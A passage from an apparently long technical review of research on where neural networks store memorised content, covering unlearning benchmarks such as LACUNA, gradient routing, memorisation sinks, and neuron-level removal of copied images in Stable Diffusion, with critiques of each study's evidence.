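*LACUNA* applies the same idea to personal data, on a larger scale and with training closer to the ordinary kind. Its researchers divided 1,200 profiles of fictional people into six groups. The profiles included details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. Before training, the researchers assigned each group a random 5% of the network's individual weights, with no overlap between groups. They excluded the token vectors, the normalisation layers and the last two layers.

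They then continued training two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on a mixture of 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, 1.4 billion tokens about the invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. Ordinary text could update every weight. For text about a person, they computed the gradient for the whole network but set it to zero outside the 5% assigned to that person's group. Finally, they trained the last two layers to answer questions, using 150 profiles that they left out of the later tests.

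The earlier benchmark trained one sentence into each copy of a model, with no ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities. It also planted content in whole feed-forward neurons, whereas *LACUNA* uses single weights and includes attention. Training on *LACUNA*'s mixture barely changed the models' scores on general tests. A classifier that looked for traces of the masks in the weights did little better than guessing, with an F₁ of 0.485 against 0.438, so a method can't easily find the planted content just by spotting weights that look unusual.

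The researchers tested unlearning methods rather than scans, and used the weights each method changed to judge where it was aiming. Each method had to make the model forget details of people in three of the groups and keep those in the other three. SimNPO retrains the whole network to make the unwanted answers less likely. MemFlex uses gradients to find modules where the unwanted and wanted data would change the weights in different directions, and retrains only those modules. AlphaEdit, which builds on the ROME editing method, changes feed-forward output matrices in a few layers. The researchers chose these layers based on earlier work rather than by running causal tracing on their own models. A fourth method, OracleGrad, was told which weights belonged to each group and changed only those of the three groups to be forgotten.

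*LACUNA* reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of precision and recall. Each weight gets a score based on how the method changed it, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget groups' share scores higher than a randomly chosen weight outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers tried several scores, such as the size of the change and whether it reversed the planting, and reported the best result for each method.

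Across both models and all four kinds of detail, AlphaEdit scored 0.500, MemFlex 0.500 to 0.501 and SimNPO 0.512 to 0.516. OracleGrad, which was told where the details had been planted, scored 0.910 to 0.915. The other three methods therefore changed weights almost regardless of where the details were.

These figures are weaker evidence about scans than they seem, because the planted weights are scattered at random. About 15% of every neuron's weights belong to the three forget groups, so a scan that ranks whole neurons would score close to 0.5 however good it was. AlphaEdit probably has a similar handicap, since its edits change a matrix in a coordinated pattern. The researchers also planted the profiles in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised them about as well. That version would be a fairer test for most scans.

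The measure also gives low scores to small edits, even when every change is in the right place. If a method changed exactly 1% of the planted weights and nothing else, the other 99% would tie with the weights outside, and the AUC would be 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. This probably doesn't explain the low scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex, because their scores didn't improve when the researchers counted only weights in the components these methods can edit. SimNPO can change any weight, so its low scores are the most informative. The researchers note that there are many ways to make an answer less likely, and retraining doesn't necessarily change the weights that store it.

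### Whether accurate targeting improved unlearning

The next table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model. The middle columns give the share of tokens that the model still predicted correctly, which should be low for details to forget and high for details to keep.

| Method | Details to forget | Details to keep | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
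| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100.0% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100.0% | 0.915 |

OracleGrad did best here but not on phone numbers, where it left 6.3% of tokens correct in the same model, compared with 1.7% for SimNPO and 1.5% for MemFlex. Its clearest advantage over SimNPO was that it did less damage. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5.

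The researchers then tried to recover the forgotten details by training each model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorised. They counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. The fewest email addresses leaked with OracleGrad, but it did no better than SimNPO for phone and licence numbers. With MemFlex, no phone numbers leaked from the 7B model, even though its edits were no better aimed than chance.

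*LACUNA* concludes that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. The email results support this, but they don't isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad also has a different training objective from the other three methods. The comparison doesn't test that objective on the whole network or on an equal number of wrongly chosen weights. If the wrong weights worked nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from the objective or from changing fewer weights.

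Two features of the design could also make the task easier for OracleGrad. During planting, questions and answers about a person updated only that person's group of weights, so those weights may have learned how to answer such questions as well as the details themselves. Changing them could then disrupt the model's ability to retrieve the details as well as remove the details themselves. The details to forget and the details to keep were also always of different kinds, because some methods performed badly otherwise. A method could pass by suppressing email addresses in general, as long as it left phone numbers alone. The test therefore doesn't show that a method can delete one person's email address and keep another's.

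### Directing content while a network trains

The two benchmarks add content to already trained models. Other researchers try to control where a network stores certain content from the start of training, so that they can later delete that part of the network. Their results are relevant to scans because they show how well content stays where experimenters put it.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the technique that *LACUNA* later adapted. The network computes its output as usual, but a mask chosen for each example blocks some of the gradients, so the example can update only certain parts of the network. The simplest demonstration used a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilds the images from them. The masks directed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the last 16. A separate decoder given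 only the last 16 could rebuild 5–9, but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues directed the learning for a single token, "California", to one coordinate of the vectors passed between layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not directed anywhere. They call this effect absorption. Once a region handles some of the data on a topic, it also helps to predict related text. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so the rest learns less about the topic. Absorption is useful to a developer who can't label every relevant document, but it also means that a region used to test a scan can hold more than the experimenters put there.

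Their largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They directed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 feed-forward neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Virology was worse affected only after the researchers briefly trained the model on ordinary text and then on two virology texts, which left the loss 0.18 above its original value on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The deleted neurons held something specific to virology, but also much that the model used for other text.

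A later version reduces this dependence. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the content to be removed. Text labelled as that content can update only the reserved weights. On some of the other text, the network trains with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learns to predict text without them.

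They first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons per layer for Spanish. Even when they left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, that text mainly updated the reserved weights. They measured this through gradients, so the result also gives some support to gradient scans like that of Stoehr and colleagues, at least for something as broad as a language. Less information leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though the range is narrow and all these models are tiny by current standards.

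They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and deleted the weights reserved for biology. They had to retrain it on 92 million tokens of biology text to bring its loss on biology back to normal. A model that had never trained on articles about biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed the same number, whereas a model that had unlearned biology by a conventional method needed only 13 million. This is good evidence that deleting the reserved weights removed the knowledge and didn't just stop the model from using it. Training this way took about 6% more computation to reach the same performance on other topics.

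### Memorisation sinks

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tried to confine the exact wording of repeated documents, a much narrower target than a language or a school subject. It first used a strict form of gradient masking, in which repeated documents could update only one set of feed-forward neurons and all other documents could update only the rest.

The model trained this way was worse at predicting new text than a normally trained one, apparently because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated documents. Deleting the memorisation neurons made it even worse, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, in which the other neurons come to depend on the memorisation neurons' output on ordinary text, even though the memorisation neurons never trained on that text. Suppose the right score for a word is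 10 and the memorisation neurons happen to add 2 to it. The other neurons then learn to supply only 8, so after deletion the score is 2 too low.

Their alternative reserves a pool of neurons, 30% of each feed-forward block in the main experiments, and activates a different part of the pool for each document. An identifier attached to the document determines which part, so every repetition of a document uses the same neurons. The remaining 70% are active for every document, so training on other documents keeps disrupting any exact wording they store. The pool neurons for a document are active less often, so the wording they store is disrupted less and accumulates. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool.

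One test used a model with about 344 million parameters, trained on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories that appeared once. A normally trained model learned the repeated stories almost perfectly. After the pool was deleted, the new model's loss on the repeated stories was about two-thirds of what it would be for a model that hadn't memorised them, and its loss on new stories was about the same as the normal model's. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens, deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

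Up to half of the gap remained, so the shared neurons had probably kept part of the wording. Models like these would be an imperfect test of a scan, because a scan that pointed to a shared neuron might be right. The method also requires the developer to recognise repeated copies of a document. It still worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but much less well when 50% were. Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested whether determined attempts at extraction could still recover the stories.

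### Is planted content too easy to find?

All these tests may be poor guides to whether a scan can find a novel that a model memorised during ordinary training. Experimenters put planted content in a limited set of weights, often quickly and separately from everything else. Ordinary training might spread a passage more thinly, across weights that also serve other text, so a scan could find planted content but miss the novel.

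Ghosal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this concern. They trained models with no restriction on which weights could change and varied only the repeated content, which was either ordinary children's stories or random strings of tokens attached to stories. They then applied Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, using Chang and colleagues' published code. Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively but was much less successful with the ordinary stories. With both methods, removing the stories harmed the model's predictions on new text more than removing the random strings did.

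They also give a mathematical reason, using a simplified network with two linear layers. Training it from a suitable starting point leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Memorising a passage with a single new component of size 1 adds 1 to that sum. Spreading the same change over four components of size ¼ adds only 4 × (¼)² = ¼, plus an amount that depends on what those components already contain. If that amount is small, training reuses components that serve other text. The proof needs several such assumptions, so it shows how entanglement can arise, but not how common it is in a real language model.

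The definitions that Chang and colleagues planted are at least ordinary prose, whereas the licence and phone numbers in *LACUNA* are closer to random strings. Such strings may suit tests on personal data, but they are a poor guide to how well a scan would find text from novels.

How widely the experimenters spread the content also affects how well a scan finds it. When Chang and colleagues planted each sentence in 1% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, the top 5% by Hard Concrete contained 48.1% of the planted neurons. When they used 0.1%, the top 0.5% contained 68.0%. Random selections of the same sizes would have contained about 5% and 0.5%. Chang and colleagues use this result to address the concern that some of the weights chosen for planting store nothing, since a model given fewer weights has to use a larger share of them. But they also suggest that the smaller set may be easier to find because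 its information is more concentrated. If so, a passage that ordinary training has spread over far more neurons would be harder to locate.

Roughly doubling the number of sentences to 328 and choosing a different set of neurons for each sentence hardly changed the results, though these checks were run only on the smallest model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The checks rule out luck, but every sentence was still planted in the same artificial way.

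Their better argument is that the methods rank in the same order in the planting test and in the removal test, which used passages the models had memorised naturally. The masks lead in both tests, but the order of the other methods agrees less closely. In both Pythia models, with content planted in 0.1% of neurons, activation size found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients did, but integrated gradients erased more of the target passage in the removal test. A shared ranking also can't show that a scan that finds 82% of planted neurons would find a similar share of the neurons that store a naturally learned passage.

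*LACUNA* responds mainly through its design, which mixes the personal data with ordinary text and uses far more weights. The planted set had to be larger than intended, because neither model memorised the details adequately with 1% or 2% of the weights per group. Even at 5%, the models memorised less than when training could use the whole network, which suggests that unrestricted training would have spread the details more widely. *LACUNA* accepts that memory in ordinary models may not be very localised, and suggests that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start.

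To test a scan on an existing model, a researcher could plant content that resembles the target as closely as possible. If the target is a novel, they could train passages from a newer book by the same author, mixed with ordinary text, into 0.1%, 1% and then 5% of the neurons in a copy of the model. If recall fell steeply as the share of neurons grew, the scan's result for the original novel would deserve little trust, because nobody knows how many neurons that novel occupies.

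## Repeating the scan with other prompts, methods and model versions

Researchers can plant content in a known place to measure how well a scan finds it. For content the model learned in ordinary training, they can at least check whether repeated scans give the same result. If a fixed set of weights stores a passage, a good scan should find those weights again when researchers use another prompt that elicits the passage, rank the components with another scoring method, or make a small change to the model. The route by which a prompt reaches those weights is more likely to vary between prompts.

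Agreement between two scans is weak evidence on its own, because both can have the same bias. The researcher needs to know how much the two located regions overlap, and how much they would overlap for reasons unrelated to the passage.

### Measuring overlap

Write A and B for two located regions in a network with N components. A common measure is intersection over union, the number of components in both regions divided by the number in at least one:

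J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions with nothing in common. Two random selections of the same sizes would share, on average,

|A| × |B| / N

components. Suppose the network has 10,000 neurons and each scan selects 200. Chance alone gives an overlap of 4, or a J of about 0.01, and random selections would share more than ten neurons less than once in 300 tries. If the scans share 80 neurons, J is 80/320, or 0.25. That looks low on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overlap is twenty times what chance would produce.

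The overlap expected by chance depends on which layers the scans select neurons from. If both scans select only from one layer of 1,000 neurons, the expected overlap is 40, and 80 is only twice that. Calculating the expected overlap for each layer and adding up the results is therefore safer.

J also falls when the regions differ in size. If one scan selects 50 neurons and the other selects 200 that include all 50, J is again 0.25, although the scans are consistent. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller region gives 1 here and 0.4 in the previous case.

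The overlap between regions found for different content is a stricter baseline than the overlap expected by chance. If the regions for two unrelated poems typically share 70 neurons, most of the 80 neurons shared by two scans of the same poem probably help with poetry or recitation in general.

Spearman's rank correlation avoids choosing a cut-off by comparing two complete rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / (N(N² − 1))

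Here dᵢ is the difference between component i's two ranks, and the formula assumes no ties. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Most components hardly affect any one passage, but they dominate the sum. Two scans can therefore have a high ρ because they rank the unimportant components similarly, even if their top 200 components differ.

### How an image generator uses a prompt

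Researchers have tested repeated scans most fully on the image generator Stable Diffusion. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the random noise added to its training pictures. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each of many steps. A separate network, the CLIP text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of vectors called the text embedding.

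The embedding guides the picture through cross-attention, in which each position in the picture draws information from the tokens of the prompt:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q comes from the unfinished picture, while K and V come from the text embedding. Softmax turns the match between Q and K into shares that add up to 1, and d is the length of the vectors being matched. A value layer computes V by multiplying the embedding by a weight matrix, so its activations depend only on the prompt.

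### A few neurons per picture

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched these value layers for neurons involved in copying training images. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 500 prompts known to trigger copying. The model reproduced a whole training image almost pixel for pixel for some prompts and only a template for others, such as the same phone case with a different pattern.

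A memorised prompt leads to nearly the same picture whatever noise the model starts from. NeMo measures this after one step by comparing the changes the model makes to different starting noises. It treats the output as memorised if the similarity between the changes exceeds 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 other prompts.

For each memorised prompt, NeMo then looks for unusually active neurons:

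z = (a − μ) / σ

Here a is the neuron's average absolute activation over the prompt, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a on prompts that aren't memorised. NeMo switches off every neuron with a z above 5 or below −5, then lowers this threshold in steps of 0.25 until the similarity drops below 0.428. In each round it also switches off more of the most active neurons in each layer, to catch neurons whose activity always varies widely. Finally, it switches the candidates back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps only those that bring the copying back.

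This left a median of 4 neurons for exact copies and 21 for templates. For 28 of the exact copies, a single neuron was enough. Without the final step, the medians would have been 26.5 and 674.5.

Switching off the selected neurons lowered the similarity between exact copies and their training images from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. The new pictures still matched their prompts, and switching off as many as 750 neurons did not significantly damage pictures from other prompts.

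The counts are small partly because of how the search works. If copying needs both neuron C and neuron D, switching off either one stops it. The final step then discards whichever it checks first and reports the other. NeMo therefore finds one small set of neurons that can stop the copying, but a different set might work equally well.

Two neurons in the first value layer were also involved in 17% of the exact copies. One was associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers. A single neuron can hardly hold the details of several photographs. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that the selected neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network, such as its convolutional layers, carry it out. The neurons would then help retrieve the images rather than store them, although the researchers describe them in the abstract as responsible for memorising particular images.

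### Recovering the pictures from other inputs

The five researchers who developed NeMo later helped test whether the method had removed the pictures. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) replaced written prompts with an automatic search for text embeddings that would make the edited model produce a given training image. Such an embedding doesn't have to match any sentence a user could type.

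They also tested a method called Wanda, which Chavhan and colleagues had applied to diffusion models in 2024. Wanda scores each weight in the feed-forward layers by multiplying its size by the size of the activations that reach it. It then removes the 1% of weights that score highest compared with an empty prompt.

The next table gives the share of exactly memorised images that the model reproduced closely in at least one of ten attempts. The Stable Diffusion 2.0 test used only 32 images.

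| Model and edit | Original prompts | Embeddings found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, all weights retrained | 0% | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, all weights retrained | 0% | 6% |

A search could in principle put the picture into the embedding instead of drawing it out of the model. To check, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same search for images that the model had not memorised, and it recovered at most 2% of them. This result depends on how long the search may run. A search three times as long recovered 25% of these images, and a much longer one could make the model produce any picture. But both groups had the same limit, so the gap between 99% for memorised images and 2% for the others is strong evidence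 that the model still contained the memorised images after NeMo had switched off the neurons it had identified.

They also applied NeMo repeatedly, each time to the embeddings that the previous round had failed to block. By the fifth round, it blocked every embedding it had been given, but a new search still recovered 99% of the images.

### Scattered triggers, activations and weights

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation in these models is not inherently local. Their three kinds of evidence come mainly from 100 embeddings that all produce the same memorised image.

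They started the search for these embeddings from 100 random points. Every search succeeded, and the resulting embeddings were further apart than the starting points. Searches that started from unrelated prompts produced similarly spread-out embeddings. Inputs far from the original caption can therefore trigger the image. The image could still be stored in a small set of weights, because many different inputs could lead to the same weights.

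The researchers then compared activations during the first step of generation, using the same starting noise each time. For each layer, they averaged the distance between activations across all pairs of embeddings. The activations for 100 embeddings of one image differed from each other about as much as those for 100 prompts for different memorised images.

This is expected in the value layers, because the activations there are the embedding multiplied by a matrix. The similar results in the rest of the network are more informative, but the measure could easily miss content stored in a few neurons. If a layer has 1,000 neurons that would otherwise contribute equally to the squared distance, and ten of them always respond identically to this image, those ten would reduce the distance by only about 0.5%.

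The comparison of weights is more directly relevant to scans. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo and Wanda on each embedding and, for each method, computed the intersection over union of the selected weights for every pair of embeddings. Wanda's agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo's was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. However, they set the value to 1 wherever neither scan selected anything, and NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, so the agreement in those three doesn't reflect any shared selections.

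An agreement of 0.6 is far above the score of about 0.005 expected from two random sets that each hold 1% of a layer's weights. But the regions for *different* memorised images overlapped about as much as those for the same image, so most of the overlap probably comes from weights the model uses for many prompts. Neither method reliably picked out weights specific to one image.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also argue against locality because the two methods tend to select different layers. However, NeMo selects only from value layers and Wanda only from feed-forward layers, so they could never have selected the same weights. Disagreement between two methods is evidence about where the content is only if both can select the same components.

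These results show that NeMo and Wanda left enough of the network intact to reproduce the images, and that what they select varies with the input. The results don't show that the images lack a compact location. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed the weights of only certain layers, and that there may be signs of locality elsewhere.

### Retraining without choosing a location

Their alternative to pruning changes the whole image network. They generate substitute pictures that resemble each memorised image in content and style without copying it. They then search for embeddings that still produce the original and train the model to produce the substitutes from those embeddings instead. They also include ordinary images and captions in the training to help preserve the model's other abilities.

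After five passes over the memorised images, the search could recover only 2% of them from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Image quality didn't suffer, as Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, fell slightly from 14.44 to 13.61. After further training on unrelated images, the recovery rate was 3%.

This is a much better result than pruning achieved, but it is weak evidence about where the images are stored, because retraining every weight will change the stored content wherever it is. An earlier unlearning method, SISS, also retrained the whole image network, and the search still recovered 39% of the images. Training against many different embeddings may therefore matter more than changing many weights. To separate these two effects, the researchers could apply the same training objective to a chosen subset of weights and to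 a random subset of equal size.

They tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small add-on matrices, but it couldn't remove the images. They see this as further evidence that removal needs global changes. But LoRA restricts the form of the change, and its add-ons can still alter every weight in a matrix, so its failure is weak evidence about where the images are.

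### The case for a narrower location

Other work on Stable Diffusion supports a distinction between how a prompt triggers a picture and how the picture is stored. Kim and No (2026) report in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that the vectors for the prompt's own words contribute little when the model copies a training image. The end-of-text vector and the padding vectors after it, which largely duplicate it, matter much more. Masking some of these vectors suppressed copying without changing the weights. The trigger can thus be narrow even if the picture is spread widely through the network.

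Some studies use "localisation" to mean finding the copied part of a picture. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how much each part of a generated picture attends to the final text token in the last step of generation. The attention was close to zero in ordinary pictures and abnormally high in copied regions. The resulting map can show that the model copied a background and not the person in front of it, but it doesn't show which weights hold the background.

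The best evidence for separable content in the weights comes from LoRA add-ons, which people share online to give an image generator a new style or character. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, split each add-on matrix into simple components by singular value decomposition. Each component has an output direction uᵢ and an input direction vᵢ. They scored it by how well these fit the K strongest directions of the original weight matrix:

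score(i) = ‖P_L uᵢ‖² × ‖P_R vᵢ‖²

P_L and P_R project a vector onto those output and input directions. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, random directions would score K²/(mn) on average.

To test the score, Yu and colleagues trained add-ons on data that included 50 pictures repeated 50 times each. When they kept only the components that scored at least as high as the random average, copying fell to the original model's level. The copying persisted and the pictures got worse when they kept only the components below that average.

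That is good evidence of partial localisation, though in directions spread across a whole matrix rather than in a handful of neurons. It doesn't answer Kowalczuk and colleagues, because an add-on confines new content to a few directions from the start, whereas Stable Diffusion learned its pictures with all its weights free to change. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) argues again for a compact location in diffusion models and proposes suppressing memorisation by projection.

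### Maps that go out of date

Developers usually fine-tune a model after its main training, and a map made before that may not hold afterwards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed this process in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned the models on tasks such as arithmetic and judging sentiment, while trying to preserve their performance on science questions. At regular intervals, they used patching to measure the effect I(e) of each connection e between components, and compared it with the value before fine-tuning:

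distance = sum over all connections of |I_new(e) − I_old(e)|

They then scaled the result to make tasks comparable. The circuits changed substantially, even for a pronoun task on which the model was already more than 85% accurate. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving feed-forward blocks.

The distance can be large even when a task hasn't moved to new components. For example, if fine-tuning doubled the effect of every connection, the distance would be large, but the same connections would still matter most. However, Chen and colleagues also report that many of the most important components changed.

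Inconsistency in the scan itself could also cause some of the movement. The researchers measured the scan's consistency by running it twice on the same model, each time with a different random fifth of the task data, and computing Spearman's correlation between the results. In a model fine-tuned to forget facts about biology, the correlation was 0.96 for feed-forward components but only 0.78 for attention, so some of the greater movement in attention could come from less repeatable measurements. A fair test would compare the change between two versions of a model with the change between two scans of the same version.

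Chen and colleagues also tested whether a map made before fine-tuning helps decide which weights to train. For arithmetic, fine-tuning only the 800 components that the scan selected worked no better than fine-tuning 800 random ones. Selecting components from the circuit found after fine-tuning worked much better, but a developer wouldn't have that map in advance.

The old map was slightly more useful for unlearning biology, where the model got 73.6% of questions wrong after training on the selected components, compared with 71.6% after training on random ones. For unlearning how to continue a repeated pattern, a skill that depends mainly on attention, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that localised editing has seemed effective because most tests involve facts, which depend more on the slower-changing feed-forward blocks.

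Their experiments didn't include memorised passages. If passages behave similarly, a map of the attention heads that retrieve a text may go out of date sooner than a map of the feed-forward weights that encode it. Either way, someone who has scanned the base version of Llama 3.1 70B for *Harry Potter* should repeat both the extraction test and the scan before making claims about the chat version.

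### Changes while the model is learning

Pythia's published checkpoints also let researchers study how the components behind memorisation change during training. Eichin and colleagues compared memorised passages that appear more than five times in the training data with those that appear five times or fewer. By step 10,000 of about 143,000, the 1-billion-parameter model ranked the correct token first for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, but many passages still failed the strict extraction test.

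Eichin and colleagues measured whether updates from other training data pointed in a direction that would strengthen or weaken the model's memory of each passage. For the frequent passages, these updates became increasingly harmful, especially in the lowest four layers. For the rare ones, the average effect was close to zero. They conclude that training keeps weakening the memory of frequent passages and that repetition restores it. The weights that encode such a passage may therefore keep changing even while the model recites it without error.

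The weights needed for retrieval seem to settle early in training. When the researchers scored weights using only information up to step 2,000, removing the top-ranked ones from the finished model ended almost all recitation. With scores from later in training, removing a tenth as many was enough. The early map was therefore still useful, unlike the old maps for arithmetic.

This result is further evidence that the top-ranked weights belong to a shared route. Most of the passages weren't yet extractable at step 2,000, so weights identified by then are unlikely to store the passages' exact wording. Eichin and colleagues also describe a shared mechanism that forms in a first-layer attention head during the first 10,000 steps. Measuring the overlap between the early and late regions for each passage would help show whether anything specific to one passage stays in place.

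The same model can give different results on another computer. Eichin and colleagues couldn't reproduce about 10–20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised. They attribute this to small numerical differences in hardware and software, which can change the top-ranked token when two are almost tied. A researcher who moves a scan to another machine should therefore repeat the extraction test there first. Otherwise, the model's failure to reproduce a passage could be mistaken for a change in where the passage is stored.

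### Reading a disagreement

When two scans of the same passage disagree, the method may be at fault. The easiest check is to repeat the scan with the same prompt and a different random seed, as with the projections behind activation maps. If the regions still differ, the scan is too noisy for a useful comparison with other prompts. If they match, testing the method on planted content can show whether it is also accurate. Different regions can both pass a removal test, as did the two sets of attention heads that researchers selected using different benchmarks.

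Suppose a reliable scan finds region A with one prompt and region B with another. The model may hold redundant copies of the passage, one in each region. In that case, removing A stops the first prompt from producing the passage, removing B stops the second, and removing both stops every prompt. Alternatively, A and B may be two routes to the same store, so removing both stops those two prompts, but a third may still reach the passage another way. The repeated rounds of NeMo look more like the second case, since each round blocked the known embeddings and the search always found new ones, although a large number of copies could produce the same pattern.

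The passage may also have no compact location. In that case, recall should fall gradually as larger regions are removed, and removing any one small region should not be enough to stop it. Wanda's results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fit this pattern. The search recovered 73% of the images after Wanda removed 1% of the weights it targets, 32% after 3%, 8% after 5% and 1% after 10%. But FID rose from 16.9 to 37.3 between the lightest and heaviest pruning, so general damage to the model probably explains part of the decline.

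One comparison suggests that location still matters to some extent. Wanda normally selects weights using all 500 prompts together. When Kowalczuk and colleagues had it select 1% of the weights separately for each prompt, the search recovered 46% of the images instead of 73%.
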